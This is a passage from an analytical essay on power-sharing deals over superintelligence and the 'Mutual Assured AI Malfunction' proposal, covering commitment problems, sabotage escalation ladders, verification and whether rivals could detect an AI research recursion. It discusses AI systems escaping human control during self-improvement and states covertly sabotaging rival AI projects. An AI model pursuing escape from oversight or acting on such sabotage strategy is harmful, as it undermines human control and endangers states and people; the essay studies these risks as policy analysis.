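# Threatened Sabotage of Rival AI Projects as a Backstop for Power-Sharing Agreements

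## Why would a promise to share power over superintelligence be hard to believe?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such AI exists yet, but several American companies are openly trying to build something like it, and international security researchers are writing more about what would happen if one state, most likely the United States or China, got there well ahead of its rivals. One proposed answer is a power-sharing agreement, in which states agree, before any of them dominates, to divide control over superintelligence or the resources it brings. Such a promise is hard to believe because whichever state pulled ahead would gain by breaking it, and no higher authority could make a great power keep it. Some strategists therefore want a backstop in which each state stays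 able to disable a rival's AI projects and lets the rival know it.

In current diplomacy, "superintelligence" has a looser meaning. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their September 2026 summit to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". They also set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), but neither divides any power. An agreement to share superintelligence in the strict sense has only been proposed.

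### What the leader might gain

A state might break such a deal to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder can get its way against all rivals and keep that position. AI might produce one because AI systems can help build better AI systems. If that loop ran fast enough, a lead of months could grow until nobody could close it. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, and they distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for instance, destroy a rival's critical infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but the rival's nuclear deterrent would stay intact. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome the deterrent too, perhaps by finding every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or by shooting down whatever missiles the rival fired back.

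Only the monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, and many specialists doubt that AI could deliver it. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that to do so, superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, called nuclear deterrence a key check on even states with very powerful technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that an AI system able to overwhelm today's rivals might not overwhelm a rival whose own AI is only slightly behind. By contrast, AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper, so that the leading state could build what it needs to disarm a nuclear rival faster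 than the rival could build countermeasures.

The dispute may stay open until the technology arrives. But a promise's credibility depends as much on expectations as on the facts. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but still think the perceived threat of one could push a rival towards extreme measures.

### What a deal would be worth

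Forethought, a research organisation, describes a deal in which the United States and China agree on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate, and install automated systems to monitor and enforce the terms. Its *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which each side controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. With a deal, each could have 5,000.

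How good the gamble looks depends on how much a state values later units compared with early ones. Forethought assumes logarithmic utility, under which every tenfold increase is worth the same, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On that scale, 10,000 units score 4 and a single unit scores 0. A state with an even chance of either has an expected score of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split gives each state 5,000 units, fifty times as many, for a score of about 3.7, so both should sign.

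A side that pulls ahead has less reason to accept an even split. If its chance of winning is *p*, gambling has an expected score of 4*p*, while the even split scores 3.7, so it prefers the split only while *p* is below about 92%. Above that, it will sign only if it gets more than half.

| Leader's chance of dominating | Sure amount worth as much to the leader as the gamble | Same for the other side | Surplus a deal would create |
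|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Some bargain is possible at any odds short of certainty, but a leader with a 99% chance of winning would insist on at least 91% of everything. The surplus from a bargain also tends to shrink with time. If the odds are 50% today and next year's news will push them to 90% for one side or the other, the surplus will drop from 9,800 units to 6,016 either way. Forethought concludes that the two powers should make a deal early, and that it could be worth compensating the side already ahead for signing now.

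The case for sharing depends heavily on its assumptions. A government that valued the ten-thousandth unit as highly as the first would prefer the gamble, which averages 5,000.5 units, to a sure 5,000. The two sides must also agree on the odds. If each believed it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand 6,310 units, but there are only 10,000 to divide. Great powers racing in secret could easily be this confident.

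### The commitment problem

Suppose they overcome those obstacles and sign at even odds. Some years later, one side's AI research surges, and its leaders come to think that a breakout, an attempt to seize a decisive strategic advantage in breach of the agreement, would succeed with 95% probability. By the same arithmetic, the attempt is now worth 6,310 units to them, against the 5,000 they get under the treaty, so they have a reason to cheat. Their rival could foresee this possibility on the day of signing, so the promise of half was worth less than half to it from the start.

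Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself now. The standard account is James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asked why two states that know roughly how a war would end would still fight, when they should be able to agree on that outcome in advance and avoid the destruction. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a country called Strongland that has an 80% chance of beating its neighbour Weakville. Splitting the prize roughly 80 to 20 would reflect their strength. If each side would lose the equivalent of ten points of the prize by fighting, both would prefer any split that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 points to war.

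States sometimes fight because they hide their strength or bluff about their resolve, and so misjudge each other. But Fearon showed that war can also break out between states that know everything about each other. In one illustration, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no effective sheriff in town, neither can make a believable promise not to. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation between rivals because each can answer a betrayal with one of its own, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

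The version closest to the AI case concerns a state whose rival is growing stronger. Fearon's model has the two dividing a prize in every period, with war as the alternative, and the winner of a war decides all later divisions. The rising state would win a war today with probability *p₁*, and from tomorrow with the higher probability *p₂*. Today it would gladly buy peace, and the most it can hand over is the whole of today's prize. Tomorrow it will demand as much as the other will bear short of war, whatever it said the day before. The declining state has to weigh one generous period and a long run of poor ones against a war at today's better odds. It prefers war if

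δ*p₂* − *p₁* > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *c* is its cost of fighting and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it cares about the future. Neither state has misread the other. The declining one is not even afraid of attack: what it fears, on Fearon's reading, is the peace it will have to accept once the other has grown.

For a patient state, with δ close to 1, the right-hand side almost vanishes and a small shift in power is enough to start a war. That looks too easy, and it comes from setting a one-off cost of war against an endless stream of prizes. Robert Powell, another political scientist, criticised this feature in a related model of Fearon's. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumed instead that war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake. If the rising state's chance of victory is about to jump by Δ, a patient rival attacks when

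Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a sudden shift in power of more than 25 percentage points makes it rational for the declining state to attack. When power shifts in smaller steps, the rising state can offer its rival enough at each stage to prevent a war, but it cannot do so when the shift is large and rapid. Powell found the same mechanism behind preventive wars, wars that start because striking first brings an advantage, and disputes over strategic territory.

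Superintelligence could cause such a shift. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War powers had years to work out their doctrines and build diplomatic channels. But under Powell's condition, even a very large shift may not make war rational. In the extreme case where a rival is about to go from even odds to certain victory, war is rational only if it destroys less than a third of what is at stake, and a full nuclear exchange would surely destroy more. Sabotage that did little damage beyond its target and did not escalate would be rational for a much smaller shift.

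German leaders had such fears in the summer of 1914. They dreaded what Russia would do with its growing military power in the Balkans, where its policy threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary. In principle Russia could have promised restraint, but Fearon judged such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing", since a stronger Russia would press harder there whatever its present government intended. He thought this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though he did not claim that it caused the war by itself.

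### Why reputation, sanctions and courts lose their hold

A promise to share power over superintelligence would be hard to believe because the usual restraints would hardly affect a state that expects to dominate everyone who might punish it. When governments keep inconvenient promises, it is partly because they want others to believe them next time, they dislike sanctions, and on some matters they obey international courts. These restraints all depend on other states being able to punish a broken promise later. A court between great powers has no police of its own, and a trade embargo hurts only a country that still needs the trade. Forethought thinks that even today, reputation and one-off sanctions are often too weak to hold a deal together when breaking it is attractive enough.

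Patell and Guest argue that the usual reasons to keep a promise could weaken for a dominant state. States normally protect their reputations because they will deal with each other again, but a dominant state might stop caring how the others treat it. Financial penalties that look enormous now could look trivial after AI had multiplied the size of the economy. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their own country seemed to profit. Even if the officials who sign are sincere, intentions can change. Their successors will face a temptation that no government has faced before, and a rival has little evidence for predicting how they would respond.

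The leading state would probably still have some reason to keep its promise. Patell and Guest point out that ruling as a hated hegemon might appeal less than growing rich as an admired one, although they doubt that this alone would reassure anybody. The ordinary penalties for breaking a promise would also regain much of their force if the lead were temporary, because a government that expects to be ahead for only three years would still have to deal with its neighbours afterwards. How much reputation restrains the leader therefore depends on whether AI can deliver lasting dominance. That is disputed, and a state that fears for its survival is unlikely to bet that it can't.

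### Threats in place of promises

States that cannot trust a promise often turn to deterrence, which means discouraging an act by making the other side expect to lose by it. The best-known case is mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power could still retaliate after being struck, so neither has reason to strike first. This is deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the gains of an act even if the act succeeded. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. Strong fortifications, for example, can deter an attacker who doubts he can get through.

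Forethought's figures help to show how denial could support a power-sharing agreement. Suppose a breakout would certainly succeed without interference, but a rival has a one-in-ten chance of wrecking it. If failure left the cheater with a single unit, the attempt would be worth 3,981 units, less than the 5,000 it already has under the deal, so even a modest chance of failure would be enough to deter it. But if a failed attempt merely returned the cheater to its treaty share, it would lose nothing by trying, and the threat would not deter it. Denial therefore deters only if failure leaves the cheater worse off, whether through lost machines and time or a worse share afterwards.

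Preventive war is the blunter alternative, which a state begins to stop a rival from growing stronger later. Pre-emption, by contrast, answers an attack that seems imminent. (Brundage uses "preemptive war" for attacks on a rival's AI programme, which are preventive in this sense.) Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that Bertrand Russell, a pacifist for most of his life, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

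In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They do not rule out such a war, because the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

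In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks early partly because nobody would believe its threat to fight later. Once its rival is stronger, it will prefer giving in to going to war, and both states know this. If it could commit itself to resisting later, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would not need to attack early. States that kept the power to wreck a breakout, and were known to be willing to use it, would be in a similar position. The leader would gain less by cheating, and the state behind could wait. Hendrycks and his co-authors call their version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

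## What exactly is the threat, and what is it meant to achieve?

Under MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed the idea with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They use the term "maiming attack" for any act that aims to disable a rival's AI project, from quiet tampering to a missile strike.

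Deterrence is only one part of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy. They also want states to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces. A government that followed all of this advice would keep building AI, probably quickly. It would give up only the attempt to dominate, and would try to stop anyone else from dominating.

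The main red line is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people (*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025). Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, which he expects to take months (quoted in *Refining MAIM*, a 2025 critique by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Ordinary commercial AI, such as a chatbot service, would not cross this line.

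### A rival in control, or out of control

The argument rests on two fears. A state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it could threaten the survival of every other state. A state that rushes to build it could lose control of the system and harm other countries as well as itself. Either prospect gives a rival that cares about its own survival a reason to sabotage the project first.

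Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, question whether any state could get far enough ahead to be so dangerous, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could quickly widen even a lead of months.

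The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more cautious about what a technical lead would bring. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance. The state would have to apply AGI to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and it would sometimes fail.

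The fear of losing control does not depend on anyone achieving dominance, because during a recursion AI systems would have wide freedom to design their successors, with very little human oversight. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even a country's allies would have good reason to be alarmed.

A power-sharing agreement could calm the fear that a rival will control advanced AI, but it would do little about the fear that the AI will escape control, since a system owned jointly by several states could escape just as a national one could. A threat against recursive self-improvement, whoever pursues it, covers both dangers, which is much of its appeal. A state might therefore have reason to sabotage a reckless project even if a treaty promised that state half of the proceeds.

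### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses from mild to severe on an escalation ladder, so that each step serves as a warning of the next. Nuclear strategists drew up similar ladders during the Cold War.

| Step | What a state does | How it might deter |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learns what the rival is building, and where | Little effect alone, but it guides later steps |
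| Covert sabotage | Secretly degrades the project through insiders or hackers | Denial: the project slows down or fails |
| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupts the project or the facilities it depends on | Denial, with an open warning |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres | Denial, at a much higher risk of war |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | Punishment |

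The authors think that physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, though Abecassis expects most forms of sabotage only to delay a project. He also notes that the top of the escalation ladder moves from denial to punishment. A state that threatened its rival's other assets over an AI project would no longer be relying on its ability to make that project fail.

Covert sabotage works poorly as a warning in this scheme, because a step warns the other side only if they notice it. When an AI model performs badly for no obvious reason, its developers may blame their own engineering and learn nothing about a rival's resolve. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace an attack to its source. This is plausible when a developer already expects sabotage, but such an attack does less to show a government that a rival has taken the second step and is prepared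 to take the third.

### Is the threat already in place?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM is already the default situation between AI powers, so it doesn't require a treaty. States only need to recognise how easily they could disable one another's projects. They argue that any government considering a bid for dominance will then expect it to fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja list the weak points of advanced AI development. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer who tried to fix all of these weaknesses soon would fall behind its rivals. Governments could start without a new policy, since intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and cyber commands already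 prepare to disrupt it.

All of that is evidence of capability, but deterrence also requires the other side to expect an attack, and the claim is weaker on that point. Abecassis asks why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage against AI projects, apart from export controls. Perhaps no project has come close enough to a recursion to provoke them, or perhaps governments do not think about AI in these terms. It will be hard to tell which explanation is right until a government has to decide whether to threaten or sabotage a rival project, so for now "mutual vulnerability" is a safer description than "mutual deterrence".

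### Keeping the standoff stable

Proponents of the standoff do not expect it to last without deliberate effort, even if it arises on its own. They cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles. Both had realised that a side able to block retaliation might be tempted to strike first, so they chose to stay vulnerable.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects. Burying a very large data centre would take years longer than building one on the surface and would cost far more, and even a rumour of such a plan could convince rivals that a breakout was coming. But fortification is hard to separate from ordinary security. The nonproliferation policy that Hendrycks and colleagues propose calls for measures to keep criminals from stealing AI models, and those measures would also hinder foreign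 intelligence services. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, which leaves much to judgement.

Under the proposal, states should also make their escalation ladders known. If each side's readiness to sabotage is common knowledge, a government is less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States should develop more ways to disable a project by cyberattack, so that leaders who felt they had to act would not resort to missiles.

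Hendrycks and Khoja think the red lines need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test where that threshold lies. They accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless. But they think governments could start with a somewhat ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks, and that if talks failed, a rival would learn from the early steps of the ladder that it had gone too far.

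Another recommendation is to build large data centres in remote places, much as the nuclear powers put missile silos far from major cities. A strike would then kill fewer people, which would also make it easier to order. That makes the threat more believable, since a government might well attack an isolated building when it would never attack a suburb. But it also removes one reason to hesitate in a crisis.

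Transparency would help states identify which AI projects to sabotage, if any. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to be able to tell a destabilising project from a data centre that serves consumers, and argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. Human inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets and pass them on, so they suggest, more speculatively, that AI systems could inspect sites instead. An AI could examine code on the site and report only whether the facility complied, though both governments would still have to trust it.

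Joint off-switches would go further, letting states that share control of a switch halt a project without attacking it. This would resemble the automated enforcement in Forethought's proposed deal more than sabotage. Governments would find it much harder to accept than a published ladder, because a state that agreed would give its rivals a power over its own industry that they could otherwise get only by force.

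### A supervised path to superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not intend the standoff to last forever. Its conclusion envisions a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and negotiated benefit-sharing. Superintelligence would still arrive, but no state would control the process alone or keep all the gains. That would in substance be a power-sharing agreement, and the threat of sabotage is meant to stop anyone from racing ahead to superintelligence before states reach it.

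Hendrycks and Khoja describe how states acting alone might come to agree on limits. At first, each state relies on its own espionage and sabotage. Governments would not normally rush to open their data centres to a rival, but the danger of a mistaken attack gives them a motive to do so. Once they can see more of each other's work, they can agree on verification, meaning shared ways of checking that everyone complies. Verification makes more precise limits possible, with sabotage in reserve against a party that breaks them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations.

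The threat could also change who gets a share. In Forethought's example, a state's bargaining strength came from its chance of winning the race. Under MAIM, a state with no hope of winning could still demand a share if it could wreck the winner's project. Russia is the obvious candidate. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries like it, with weak AI programmes, might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals or stealing their best models. Hendrycks and colleagues leave open how large the shares should be and who would supervise the recursion, the questions negotiators would find hardest.

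A more modest case for the threat is that it could help even if a state decided to race whatever its rivals did. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such a state would have to spend money on protection that could have gone into research, and that it might choose less dangerous methods to stay clear of the red line. If it ignored one escalation after another, the other states would at least learn its intentions. These benefits amount to time and information, so their value depends on whether the other states have a better plan to carry out in the meantime.

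### Why it is not nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately recalls MAD, but Hendrycks and Khoja say the parallel was mainly a teaching device. Unlike MAD, which depends on retaliation after an attack, MAIM depends on disabling a project before it becomes dangerous, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

A game-theoretic paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), helps to explain why a threat of retaliation would not be enough. Consider a nuclear power that is thinking of striking first. With probability π, the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal and wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise, the attacker suffers devastation *D*, and the attempt costs *I* in any event. If waiting means survival, which the model counts as zero, striking is better only when

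*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 10. An attacker with a 90% chance of success would strike for any prize worth more than about 22. With a 10% chance, the prize would have to be worth more than 1,000. A secure retaliatory force therefore makes it sensible for both sides to wait.

In this model, the follower in a race to AGI cannot rely on retaliating after the leader finishes. If the leader succeeds and keeps control of the AGI, it dominates the follower in every domain, and if it loses control, both are ruined. A deterrent therefore has to take effect while the leader is still developing AGI. This conclusion relies on the strong assumption that AGI brings complete dominance, which CNAS and many others dispute. A follower that would still have a working nuclear arsenal could wait longer before acting.

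Judgement is harder under MAIM than under MAD because states have to act earlier. A government that relies on MAD can wait for evidence of an attack, but under MAIM it has to assess an unfinished project inside another country. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether it could see enough to do so. The two also differ in what counts as success, since MAD works as long as nobody uses the weapons, while states might use the lower steps of a MAIM escalation ladder quite often without the regime collapsing. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose MAIM only for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify.

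Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject Wildeford and Delaney's complaint that MAIM lacks MAD's reliable retaliation and clear attribution. Their reply is fair, but it raises another problem. They call maiming "preemption" and speak of imminent threats, while the original paper called it preventive sabotage. "Preventive" seems more accurate, because a recursion that might produce superintelligence within months, which its owner might then use against others, falls short of an imminent attack. Governments and international lawyers are generally much readier to excuse preemption than prevention.

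This disagreement extends to who would be the aggressor. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, and colleagues described threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that those words fit the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. Their answer is persuasive if the target is trying to dominate. But a government whose private companies are pursuing a profitable technology may not believe that it is seeking dominance, and would probably see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

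### Forecast and advice

MAIM can easily be read as either a prediction that states will sabotage each other or a recommendation that they should. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy treats it mainly as a forecast, summarising the argument as a claim that great powers will fear for their survival and therefore stop their rivals by force. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the distinction more carefully. They predict that states will have both the motive and the means for sabotage, and propose escalation ladders, talks and verification to make the result less dangerous.

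The proposals are nevertheless advice to governments, and the authors' allies promote them that way. Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, has urged policymakers to "put this strategy into action".

How risky that advice is depends on whether the forecast is right. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics who warn of escalation are really objecting to the race to superintelligence, because frightened states would attack each other with or without a doctrine. If so, clear escalation ladders and inspections can only help. But if most governments would otherwise have stayed passive, teaching them to threaten one another's data centres would create a new danger. Hendrycks and Khoja think passivity is unlikely, since American analysts already understand the stakes and Chinese analysts presumably do too. They add that norms can change quickly, and that MAD would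 have sounded absurd in 1930. This argument shows that governments could come to accept such threats, but not that they would have made them unprompted.

The idea of using force against AI projects is older than MAIM. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called in *TIME* for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI development. As MIRI recounts, he wrote that the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated it. His threat would enforce an existing agreement, whereas MAIM begins between rivals who have none. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* supplied much of the reasoning about the AI race. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they concluded that this race would be even more dangerous for international stability than the nuclear race.

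The real-world precedents come from efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet computer worm to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, and Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria. In both cases, the target was much weaker than its attackers and had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China would each be threatening an equal.

### What governments have said

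No official statement adopting, echoing or rejecting MAIM by name had come to light by early December 2026. The closest American discussion comes from outside government, where CNAS recommends that American officials use a simulated crisis to work out when and how they might keep China from building AGI. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China, and preparations to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented this as a case for considering attacks on Chinese data centres. The recommendation is milder than that, since the exercise might well persuade officials that they have no good option.

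Public policy in Washington has mostly concerned matters other than sabotage threats. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare 2026) describes two June 2026 directives on AI security as a more cautious turn, after the Trump administration had given American firms a relatively free hand. In November, Representative James Walkinshaw argued that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking its systems any more than Americans do (DiMolfetta and Robles 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*). Walkinshaw shares the concern about losing control of AI, but he proposes dialogue to address it.

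The Chinese government has objected to measures far short of sabotage. Its foreign ministry criticised the head of the AI company Anthropic for urging Washington to curb China's AI capabilities, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson, asked about competing AI partnerships, rejected "camp-based confrontation" and called for an end to zero-sum thinking. In Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026), another spokesperson wanted new United Nations rules for the cybersecurity risks of AI. Beijing would presumably condemn an open American doctrine of sabotage, but these remarks don't show what it would do if it detected an American recursion.

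Official silence is weak evidence about secret plans, since governments rarely disclose covert operations and can warn rivals privately. It is stronger evidence against the claim that a deterrence regime already exists, because Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, and nothing public suggests that it is.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

Whether the threat would change anyone's behaviour is a further question, and Abecassis offers a way to test it. He draws on general work on deterrence, including Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, and illustrates it with Taiwan. The United States wants to prevent a Chinese invasion. Its implied red line is the start of a large-scale attack, and the threatened response includes possible military intervention and severe economic harm. In MIRI's framework, a threat of this kind needs to meet seven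 conditions:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The other side believes that it has the means to carry out the threat.
5. The other side believes that it has the will to do so, despite the costs to itself.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the other side could gain from the action.
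7. The other side's decisions respond sufficiently to costs and benefits.

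## Could a rival see a breakout in time?

A rival could probably see the preparations for a breakout, because the largest data centres are hard to hide. Telling when the AI systems inside them had begun to do their own research would be much harder. That makes Abecassis's first three conditions for deterrence, which concern the red line, difficult to meet.

### Four obstacles to watching a rival

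Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, describes two mistakes a government could make. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for dominance and sabotage the project. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model architecture, and the government would do nothing until it was too late. Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes: the usual indicators of progress are poor, progress may be too fast to follow, many organisations share in the work, and spying can provoke the state being watched.

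Governments can count chips and data centres fairly well, but better algorithms and more efficient use of data leave few physical traces. Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 cost much less and needed much less infrastructure than the leading American models, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. R1 did not give China dominance, so American intelligence did not miss a breakout, but the world learned of the model only because DeepSeek released it. A government attempting a breakout would presumably keep its best model secret.

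Hendrycks and colleagues have more faith in computing power as an indicator. They cite analyses that find a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. That is strong evidence about models in general, which range from tiny to enormous, but it is less help in judging whether one secret project is six months ahead of another, since two projects of the same size can differ widely in their algorithms.

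Nuclear weapons were easier to detect. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, Washington learned of the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, from radioactive particles that British and American weather aircraft collected on paper filters in the days and weeks after the explosion. Even then, some senior officials did not believe that the American monopoly was over until other intelligence confirmed it. Superintelligence will probably have no equivalent of the paper filters, according to the essay, and people may take some time to accept that it has arrived.

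Arnold's worry about speed comes from the idea of a "fast takeoff", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described as lasting minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. But a rival would first have to notice the recursion, persuade its own leaders of what was happening and choose a response, which would then need time to take effect. If a recursion took six months and those first three steps took five, the sabotage would have one month to work.

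The number of developers also makes a breakout harder to spot. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, some spread over several sites, with more in allied countries. China may still have an easier task than the United States, because security at American laboratories is lax and an open society is easier to spy on. Leading Chinese firms have close ties to a secretive state, although they also publish many of their models, which foreigners can study.

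Finally, a spy with enough access to judge a rival's progress can often steal its methods too, and the target cannot know which the spy intends. The Cold War superpowers tolerated some espionage, but botched missions occasionally came close to causing a dangerous escalation. Arnold also expects that under MAIM, states will spread false information that understates their progress to rivals, since a project that seems to be behind is less likely to be sabotaged.

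Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM did not create the problem of bad intelligence. But MAIM depends on governments acting on what they see, so bad intelligence undermines it more than it would a policy of waiting.

### A line that developers approach by degrees

The red line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is easy for an outside rival to recognise. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the resulting recursion sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

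Real laboratories are approaching this point gradually. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the stages. Until 2023, the company's staff wrote their own code. They then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and later used agents that could edit whole files. By 2026, agents were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents, and the average engineer was shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic said that AI could not yet design and build its own successor without people, but that this might come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

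METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, then tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index of capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

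These margins are wide given how much access METR had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. A foreign government relying on the published version would know METR's conclusions but could not check them.

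Anthropic's own thresholds have proved hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Another threshold marks the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company announced on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but a rival's intelligence service would struggle to tell from them whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold.

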